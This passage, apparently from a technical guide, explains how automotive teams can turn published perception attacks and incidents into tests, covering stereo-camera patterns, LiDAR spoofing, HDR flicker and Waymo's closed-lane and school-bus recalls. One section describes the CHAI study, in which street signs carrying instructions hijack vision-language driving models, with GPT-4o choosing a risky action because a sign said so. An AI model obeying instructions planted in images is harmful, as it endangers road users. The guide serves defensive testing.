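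The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Many production systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a sign is in view for 30 frames, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each frame, independently of the others. If one recognition is enough to store the sign, the attack hides it for the whole approach only 4% of the time. Memory also makes fake signs more effective. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that the software has only a 10% chance of recognising in each frame would be stored 96% of the time. A test of sign recognition therefore has to cover both missed signs and false ones over a whole approach.

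Results for LiDAR have changed with the hardware. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker sends false echoes so that the sensor reports objects that aren't there. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares three older sensors with six newer ones. Five of the newer sensors and none of the older ones vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder for false echoes to produce a consistent distance. Another protection is fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable form and rejects echoes that lack it.

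According to Zhang and colleagues, creating a false object within 5 metres of the car remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. They consider a moving false object at medium range more feasible, because prediction software may extend its path into the car's lane and make the car brake. A spoofing result from 2019 is therefore weak evidence about a car with a 2026 sensor, but it may still apply to older cars in the same company's fleet.

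### From a published finding to a test

A fixed procedure helps the team spend little time on findings that don't apply to its car. The order of the steps matters because the early ones take minutes and the later ones can take weeks.

1. Log the finding. Record the sensor and software, the distance and speed, the failure rate with and without the alteration, and whether a car actually drove.
2. Check whether the car uses the same kind of sensor and the same method. If it doesn't, write down why and go to step 9.
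3. Ask whether the condition also occurs without an attacker.
4. Reproduce the failure at the cheapest level that could show it, together with an unaltered control.
5. Repeat it in closed loop to find out whether the driving changes.
6. Widen the single published pattern to a range of parameters.
7. Set a pass mark based on the hazard.
8. Keep some variants back from the developers.
9. Set a review date, and list the changes that would bring it forward, such as a new camera.

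A failure that the team can't reproduce in step 4 may still be real. Wang and colleagues asked for the source code of the stop-sign attacks they wanted to test, but none of the original researchers could provide it. They recreated two attacks and used images supplied by the researchers behind a third. Those images succeeded only 5% of the time against one detector, possibly because it was trained differently from the original detector. The team should ask the researchers for help, or try several variants, before closing the entry.

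### Working through the stereo-camera study

A stereo camera estimates distance with two lenses a short way apart. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift in pixels, the distance to the point is

Z = fB/d

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an obstacle 20 metres away shifts by 6 pixels between the two images. If the software matches the wrong points and measures a shift of 3 pixels, it places the obstacle 40 metres away. Repeating patterns, such as railings, make wrong matches likely because many points look the same.

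*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that simple repeating patterns can control this error. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. On a real vehicle, a pattern visible for half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The effect also appeared in CARLA simulations at speeds up to 40 km/h.

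The log entry should list every system tested, because the list determines which cars the finding concerns. The 2026 study tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that fuses stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. Software that infers distance from single images doesn't match points in this way, so a team whose car uses it can stop at step 2. The finding still concerns a car with stereo cameras and LiDAR. *DepthVanish* (2025), an earlier study of patterns that mislead stereo cameras, suggests combining several ways of measuring distance as a defence, but the 2026 study also targeted a fusion model, so a team shouldn't assume that fusion solves the problem.

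Earlier work makes the finding more credible. *DoubleStar* (2021) used strong lights to make stereo software report a nearby obstacle that wasn't there. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identified repeated blocks as one of the three most important features of patterns that mislead stereo networks.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the 2026 research, says the same errors can happen without an attacker. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives stripes on a fence as an example and quotes her as saying, "It becomes a safety problem." The finding therefore belongs on the list of ordinary failure modes, with an exposure rate, rather than on the list of possible attacks. The team can estimate that rate from its own recordings by counting how often the stereo distance to a fence, shutter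 or railing differs sharply from the LiDAR distance, or jumps between frames.

**Simplest reproduction.** The team's existing recordings may already contain the failure. If they don't, the team can park the car in front of a striped barrier and compare the reported distance with a laser measurement. It should then repeat the measurement with a plain board and with an irregular pattern of similar contrast. If only the repeating pattern produces the error, contrast alone isn't the cause. Pasting a pattern into existing recordings is less reliable, because the pattern has to be placed exactly right in both stereo images, and a small mistake creates its own distance error.

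A release test needs a measurement of the true distance that doesn't depend on matching images. In the 2025 patch study, a small ground vehicle drove towards the patterns but had no LiDAR, so computed distances served as the reference. That is acceptable for comparing patterns but not for a release test.

The team then needs a closed-loop driving test, in simulation or on a track, to find out whether the car brakes because of the false distance or fails to brake for a real obstacle. In the Florida demonstration, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. A planner might ignore an error that affects only part of an object, or it might react to the nearest point.

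**Widening the range.** A test that copies the published pattern would miss most of the objects that could cause the same error. The team can turn the demonstration into a range like this:

| Parameter | In the demonstration | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Pattern on the back of a vehicle | Fences, railings, shutters, grilles and barriers as well |
| Pattern | Stripes or checks | Several spacings and directions, some irregular |
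| Time in view | 0.5 s | From a few frames to the whole approach |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h in simulation | Up to the highest speed in the operating domain |
| Direction of error | Closer and farther | Both, scored separately |

Overestimating distance is dangerous because the car brakes too late. In the earlier stopping example, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road had 20 metres to spare for all perception errors. A 20-metre overestimate that lasts until the car should brake would use all of it. The team might therefore set the pass mark at a maximum overestimate of 10 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or half a second at that speed, for missed detections. On a wet road, only about 3 metres are left for both errors together.

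An underestimated distance can cause unnecessary braking. In the earlier false-alarm example, the car behind hit the braking car if the braking lasted longer than about 1.7 seconds. Braking only for the half second the pattern is visible would stay well below that limit, but emergency braking from 40 km/h to a full stop takes 1.9 seconds. The test should therefore record how long the braking lasts after the pattern disappears.

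The testers could give the developers recordings of fences and shutters, and hold back railings, grilles and several spacings. Holding back whole types of object is a harder test than holding back random images of the same fence. The team should review the entry whenever the camera, the distance between the lenses or the matching software changes, and otherwise perhaps once a year.

### Signs that give instructions to a language model

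Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign in the street can override such a model's driving decisions. One target was DriveLM, which prompts the model with a series of questions about the car's camera images and derives an action from the answers. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the action the attacker wanted in 81.8% of cases.

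That figure counts the model's answers to images, not test drives. The researchers also tested the model on images they had not used to design the signs, and on photographs taken by a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action with and without a sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
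|---|---|---|---|---|
| New road images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o almost never made the wrong choice without the sign. InternVL chose the attacker's action in 51% of the new road images with the sign, but it also did so in a third of them without it, so the sign accounts for only 18 percentage points. In one of the robot tests, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still told the car to proceed because the sign said to.

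The decision at step 2 is simple for most manufacturers. As the Italian car magazine MotorBox points out, the study isn't evidence that cars now on sale are vulnerable, because it tested general-purpose models and not the more specialised software in production cars. A team whose car has no general-purpose model can log the finding without writing a test, but should review the entry as soon as anyone proposes adding one.

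This finding is much more urgent than the stereo one for a team that uses a vision-language model to choose actions. Roads are full of text that isn't meant for the car, such as advertisements, slogans on lorries and placards at a demonstration, but the car also has to obey some written instructions, like a road worker's stop sign. A fix that makes the model ignore all text would pass a test containing only misleading signs, so the test needs genuine instructions as well. The test also has to run in closed loop with every safeguard active, because an independent emergency brake might stop the car whatever the model decides.

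The review should be scheduled for whenever the model is updated. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew instructions into images and diverted GPT-4V from its task in 15.8% of cases. They found that the attack requires a model that is good at reading text and following instructions. A newer model may be better at both, so an upgrade that improves driving in general could make this weakness worse. The upgrade could also remove the weakness, and only testing the new model would show which had happened.

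### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

A camera can record a scene with both bright and dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them, a method known as temporal high dynamic range (HDR). In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) showed that pulsed light can spoil the merged image because it reaches some exposures more than others. They tested eight camera platforms, including the one in a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot.

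The car was parked, with the pulsed light 3 metres in front of the camera. The image of a traffic cone darkened severely in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. With an object ahead, openpilot's display normally showed a red blocked path, but under the light it showed no path. Domeke and colleagues state that this doesn't establish that object detection, sensor fusion, planning or control failed.

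The attack was effective only in a narrow range of conditions. On a phone camera, the change in brightness fell by about four-fifths when the researchers moved the light from 2 metres to 8. It fell by about nine-tenths when they raised the surrounding light from darkness to 27 lux, slightly more than the street lighting in the IIHS pedestrian tests. An attacker would therefore need to be close to the car on a dark road, where an ordinary bright lamp might also dazzle the camera.

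A full track test of the attack is hard to justify on this evidence, but a similar effect can occur without an attack. LED lamps also flicker, and earlier imaging research has documented that this can disturb temporal HDR. A team can bench-test its camera in front of LED traffic lights, headlamps and roadside displays, and compare the images with those taken under steady light. If the camera captures its whole brightness range in a single exposure, the study doesn't apply and the team can close the entry.

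If flicker does spoil the image, the next step is to check whether the car detects the problem. Domeke and colleagues warn that fusion software may keep using a corrupted image if nothing marks it as faulty. The team can replay the bench images through its degradation detection, which costs far less than a night of track testing.

### How quickly to act

Testing quickly matters most when ordinary objects can trigger the weakness in cars already on the road. A manufacturer with thousands of stereo-camera cars should try to reproduce the fence problem within days. If the car brakes dangerously, it may need a temporary measure, such as a lower maximum speed for the affected function. Requiring radar to confirm an obstacle before hard braking would reduce false alarms, but it could make the car miss pedestrians, so temporary measures need testing too.

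Teams that follow preprints can start building tests earlier. For example, Bhupathiraju and colleagues posted their paper on 14 September 2026, about two months before they were due to present it at a computer-security conference. Burbano and colleagues released their code and data, which makes it easier for both testers and attackers to reproduce the failure.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a weakness privately to the manufacturer and agree on a date for publication. In the software industry, this date is commonly 90 days after the report. A carmaker may need longer, because it has to test the fix on a vehicle, and some weaknesses require new hardware. The manufacturer can shorten the process by publishing a contact address and telling the researchers what it found when it tried to reproduce the weakness. Disclosure is more complicated for components, since a camera supplier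 has to warn every company that builds the camera into a vehicle or robot.

UN Regulation No. 155, which applies in the EU and Japan among other places, requires manufacturers to monitor for cyberattacks, threats and vulnerabilities, check whether their protection still works against new ones, and respond within a reasonable time. They must report their monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation sets no general deadline in days for a fix and doesn't specify which published attacks a manufacturer has to reproduce.

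It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a striped fence, which involves no attacker. That case falls under ISO 21448, which also expects manufacturers to watch for new hazards after release. If the security department handles the regulation and the safety department handles ISO 21448, each may assume the other is responsible for the stereo finding. A single log shared by both departments avoids this.

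Shared databases could save companies from repeating the same work. Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helped to set up, collects driving scenarios for developers and regulators. But common scenario formats mainly describe roads and movements, while a perception test also needs details of surface appearance, lighting and the camera's properties. Some research datasets supply part of this information. The MonoTrap dataset in *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) contains 26 scenes with visual illusions, such as false holes in walls, recorded with a stereo camera and a LiDAR reference. It is mainly meant to mislead software that estimates depth from a single image, so it would complement a test with fences but not replace it.

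Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit driving systems. This would quickly show which attacks transfer from one system to another. A manufacturer would still have to repeat the relevant attacks on its own car.

### Improbable attacks and overcrowded test suites

Engineers often object that attacks are too unlikely to be worth testing. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply remove the sign, which also works on human drivers. Adding a test for every new paper will leave less time to test for rain, glare and other everyday driving conditions.

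Testing every attack on a track would take much longer than testing with altered recordings. If a team gave each of 200 attacks 30 ten-minute track runs, the runs would take 1,000 hours. Fifty altered 20-second recordings per attack would total about 56 hours of data, which ten computers could process overnight if they kept up with real time. The team can therefore use recordings alone for improbable attacks, unless the results are alarming.

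The team can also group attacks by the error they cause. Strong lights in front of a stereo camera, false LiDAR echoes and repeating patterns can all make the software report an obstacle that doesn't exist or place a real one too close. A single closed-loop test that inserts these errors at various distances and for various lengths of time covers the planner's response to all three attacks. The team then only needs a simple check of whether each attack can produce the error on the car's own sensors.

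The objection is weakest where step 3 finds a natural trigger, such as a fence, because a car can drive past one without anyone intending a crash. It is stronger for an attack that uses pulsed light at close range in the dark, and a team can reasonably leave that attack untested while it tests for LED flicker. The team should record the reason in the log so that the next engineer doesn't have to repeat the analysis.

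### Training to the test

A second objection is that developers will train their software on the published patterns until it passes, without making it safer. The CHAI experiments show that the gap between familiar and new cases can be large, though they measured attacks rather than defences. In a drone-landing task, signs designed for one camera view fooled GPT-4o in 84% of cases on the views used for the design but in only 48% on new ones. Signs designed for many views fooled it in 73% and 71% of cases, respectively. A defence developed against a single pattern may be just as narrow, which is a reason to give developers a wide range of variants from the start.

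Variants held back from the developers measure how much of the problem remains. If the software handles every fence the developers had but fails on a third of the railings they never saw, it has probably learned only those particular fences. The number of held-back variants limits how much a pass can prove. If the software passes on ten variants picked at random, the team can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 26% of all possible variants. With 60 variants, the limit falls to 5%.

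A held-back variant also loses its value as a test once the testers tell developers which railing caused the failure, because the developers can then fix the system's response to that railing. Testers can delay this by reporting only the type and size of the error, but engineers often need the recording to find the cause. It is more practical to hand over the failed variant and replace it with a new one of the same type. This is easy if the team has defined a parameter range, because it can draw new spacings or surfaces whenever it needs them. For the same reason, companies can share the range in a public database while each keeps its own variants private.

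Besides training on more examples, developers can try to remove the cause in the depth calculation itself, as Rampazzi says her group does. For classical matching algorithms, the group developed a software change that recognises a repeating pattern and keeps the system from choosing a wrong distance. If the change works as intended, it should perform about as well on unfamiliar railings as on the fences used in development, which testers can check with the held-back variants.

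## Deciding on release and retesting after every fix

Suppose a new software version passes every test but one. In one of every fifty simulated approaches, the car enters a freeway lane that road workers have closed with cones. The team can fix the software, add a safeguard, exclude the condition from the operating domain, or hold the release, but it then has to show that its choice worked. Waymo's record in 2026 shows that a reasonable-looking remedy can still fail, in one case twice.

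### Choices after a failed test

Fixing the software is the only option that can remove the weakness, but it is slow. Retraining a network to recognise cones may also change how it handles everything else, so the team has to run the whole test suite again.

A safeguard leaves the weakness in place but limits the harm. It helps most if it doesn't depend on the perception that failed. Slowing down for roadworks, for example, doesn't help if the car fails to recognise them. A list of planned closures from the road authority works even if the cameras miss every cone, but it won't include a lane that police closed ten minutes ago. For some of those cases, California lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and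 Transit*).

Excluding a condition works only if somebody can recognise it in advance. A map is enough to keep a car off all freeways, but keeping it out of only the closed lanes is much harder, because the car would have to recognise them, which is the ability that failed the test. An exclusion can also apply to certain hours. After Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district asked the company to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, and the district was still asking in January 2026.

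Holding the release keeps the previous version on the road, and that version may be worse. If the old software enters one in twenty of the closed lanes it encounters and the new software enters one in fifty, holding the release means that vehicles enter closed lanes two and a half times as often. In that case the team should keep both versions off freeways until it has a fix.

### The safety case for a known failure mode

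Three standards describe what the team must document. ISO 21448 calls for evidence that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and for a recommendation to release the system, release it with conditions, or reject it. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a complete safety case, an independent assessment of it, and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold once the cars are in service. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for evidence about the trained network and its data, such as whether the training recordings included enough lane closures.

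For the closed lane, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets |
| Known causes | The detector misses widely spaced cones; the planner ranks another hazard above the closure |
| Measures | Retrained detector, changed priorities, map of planned closures |
| Evidence | 3,000 varied closures without an incursion, and results with each measure switched off |
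| Gaps | No recordings of closures in heavy rain |
| Remaining risk | Workers on foot in the lane, who have no protection from a car that enters |
| Reason to reopen | Any incursion on the road, or a change to the detector, planner or map |
| Accepted by | A named person, until a fixed date |

None of the three standards sets a universal acceptable failure rate, so the manufacturer must choose one and defend it. The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to stop the service and should not be responsible for meeting the release date. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides on driving restrictions and urgent software changes, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. Regulators can overrule such a decision, but in the United States they can usually do so only after release.

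### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA describes 13 incidents. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

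Waymo states that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs, which points to a perception fault. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars in the Bay Area failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to another hazard, or both. These faults need different tests, since a better cone detector would not have helped if the planner was at fault.

As a remedy, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded remote assistance. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

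Waymo's incursions resumed in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the car news site AutoSpies, which cites the next recall filing. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

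On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too. On 19 November, it filed a second recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had no software remedy yet. The published descriptions of the autumn incidents don't distinguish perception failures from planning failures.

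Because every car runs the same software, many can fail at the same closure. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. An early sign came in April 2024, when six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed road at a San Francisco freeway ramp. One had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and the others, along with some human drivers, followed it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). A simple safeguard would be to route the rest of the fleet away as soon as one car enters a closure.

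### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and describes the recalls as "standard steps" in its safety approach. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claimed that its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

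These figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. Suppose a car drives one mile in 100,000 past an active lane closure and is a thousand times as dangerous there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate rises by only 1%, too little to notice in fleet statistics, despite the much greater risk to workers at the closure. A good average is therefore not enough to justify closing the entry for a known failure mode.

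### School buses after the remedy

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the system sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

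By this account, the vehicle detected the bus, but its prediction and planning failed. Both the old and the new release would therefore have passed a test of the bus detector.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed an urgent fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December, after its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

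The same dangerous behaviour can have another cause, as an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus, then asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The report doesn't establish why the car sent the question. Its perception software may have classified the lights with low confidence, or the question may have been routine. Either way, a simulation of the car alone would not have found this failure, so the test has to include the remote assistant and some wrong answers from them.

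Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo said in 2025 that its updated software already did better than people. Comparing the cars with human drivers is useful for estimating the total risk to children, but doing better than people is a poor reason to accept a particular fault. A manufacturer can correct a fault in its whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency acted because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is meaningful evidence, because the company received 12 citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025,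 and at that rate it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. A later change may have worked where the recall remedy fell short. But the cars may also now meet fewer school buses, or fewer violations may lead to a citation, and NHTSA would need the number of encounters to tell.

### The officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

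No sensor on the car could have detected the officer at that moment. The system needed to keep the instruction in memory, as production cars do with a traffic sign until they have passed it. The public accounts don't show where this failed. The tracker may have dropped the officer, or the planner may have treated the order as valid only while the officer was in view.

A test for this failure should hide the officer for between half a second and half a minute, with and without cross-traffic. It also needs runs in which the officer reappears and waves the car on, or leaves for good, because otherwise a car that never moves again would pass.

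Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. It filed the recall two weeks later. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already installed the fix. A recall notice is therefore not evidence that the fix works, or that the danger began or ended on the date it was filed.

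### Regression testing

A regression test is one that the team repeats on every new software version to check that an old failure has not returned. The suite should start with fixed cases, including a recording or reconstruction of every known incident. Because these cases never change, a difference in the result comes from the software or from chance. Each release also needs new held-back variants. For a lane closure, these could vary the cone spacing, the light, the speed, and the hazard that might make the car leave its lane.

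Each case has to run several times, as on a test track. The car must stay out of the closed lane in all of 29 runs to give 95% confidence that it enters the lane in fewer than one run in ten.

If each of 500 test cases has a 1% chance of failing at random, about five will fail on every release, and engineers may get used to rerunning a failed case until it passes. It is better to set the number of runs in advance and compare the old and new versions' failure rates. Suppose the old version fails a case in 2 of 100 runs and the new one in 9 of 100. Chance alone would produce a rise this large only about 3% of the time. But across 500 such cases there would be about 15 false alarms, so the team should repeat the suspicious cases with new runs before attributing their failures to the new software.

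Retraining calls for the most care because, as in the fusion tests, the overall result can improve even when new failures appear. For example, the retrained version may miss a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night whom the old version detected. The team should therefore examine every case that passed before and now fails.

The school-bus fault also shows why the suite has to run on the complete driving system. The engineers who changed the prediction method had no obvious reason to test a feature that keeps the car out of a bus's way. A closed-loop test in which the car had to wait until a stopped school bus turned off its lights could have exposed the fault before release.

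Some teams send new software to a small part of the fleet first, which finds frequent failures quickly but not rare ones. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, the 12 citations amount to one per 1.2 million miles. If 1% of the fleet had received the new release first, those cars would have driven 20,000 miles a week and taken about 60 weeks to receive one citation.

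### How many miles show that a fix worked

Suppose a failure occurred once per 100,000 miles before a fix. By the rule of three, the team needs about 300,000 miles without that failure to say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. If the fix had no effect, the chance of driving that far without the failure would be only 5%.

Suppose a perception failure occurred about once every 100,000 miles before a fix. Driving 300,000 miles without a recurrence doesn't show that the failure is gone, because a fix that only halves the rate has a 22% chance of passing the same test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, the team needs 3 million clean miles. The team also can't keep testing new fixes until one passes. A useless fix has a 5% chance of passing the 300,000-mile test, so if the team tests five in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

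The calculation assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly, but it usually knows only a handful of incidents. Suppose k failures happened in M miles before the fix and none in N miles after it. If the fix changed nothing, the chance that all k would fall in the earlier period is

(M / (M + N))ᵏ

Setting this to 5% gives the mileage required. In each row of the table, the old rate appears to be one failure per 100,000 miles:

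| Failures before the fix | Miles before the fix | Clean miles needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 510,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 350,000 |
| 30 | 3,000,000 | 315,000 |

After a single incident, the team needs more than six times the simple figure, because that incident may have been bad luck.

Miles are often the wrong unit. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers 300,000 in about a day, but in July hardly any of those miles would include a school bus. Encounters are a more useful measure. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's chief safety officer, the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. For closed lanes, the team should count separate closures, because seven cars entering the same closure are closer to one failure than to seven.

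Incidents may return even after a long period without them. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones on three dates in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. At that rate, the 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October would have brought incidents on about eight dates. If there really were none, the June remedy would have passed this test easily. Yet eight incidents followed in the next five weeks. Public accounts don't explain the change. Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so its cars may have met kinds of closure they hadn't met over the summer. After such an expansion, a team has to collect at least some of its evidence again.
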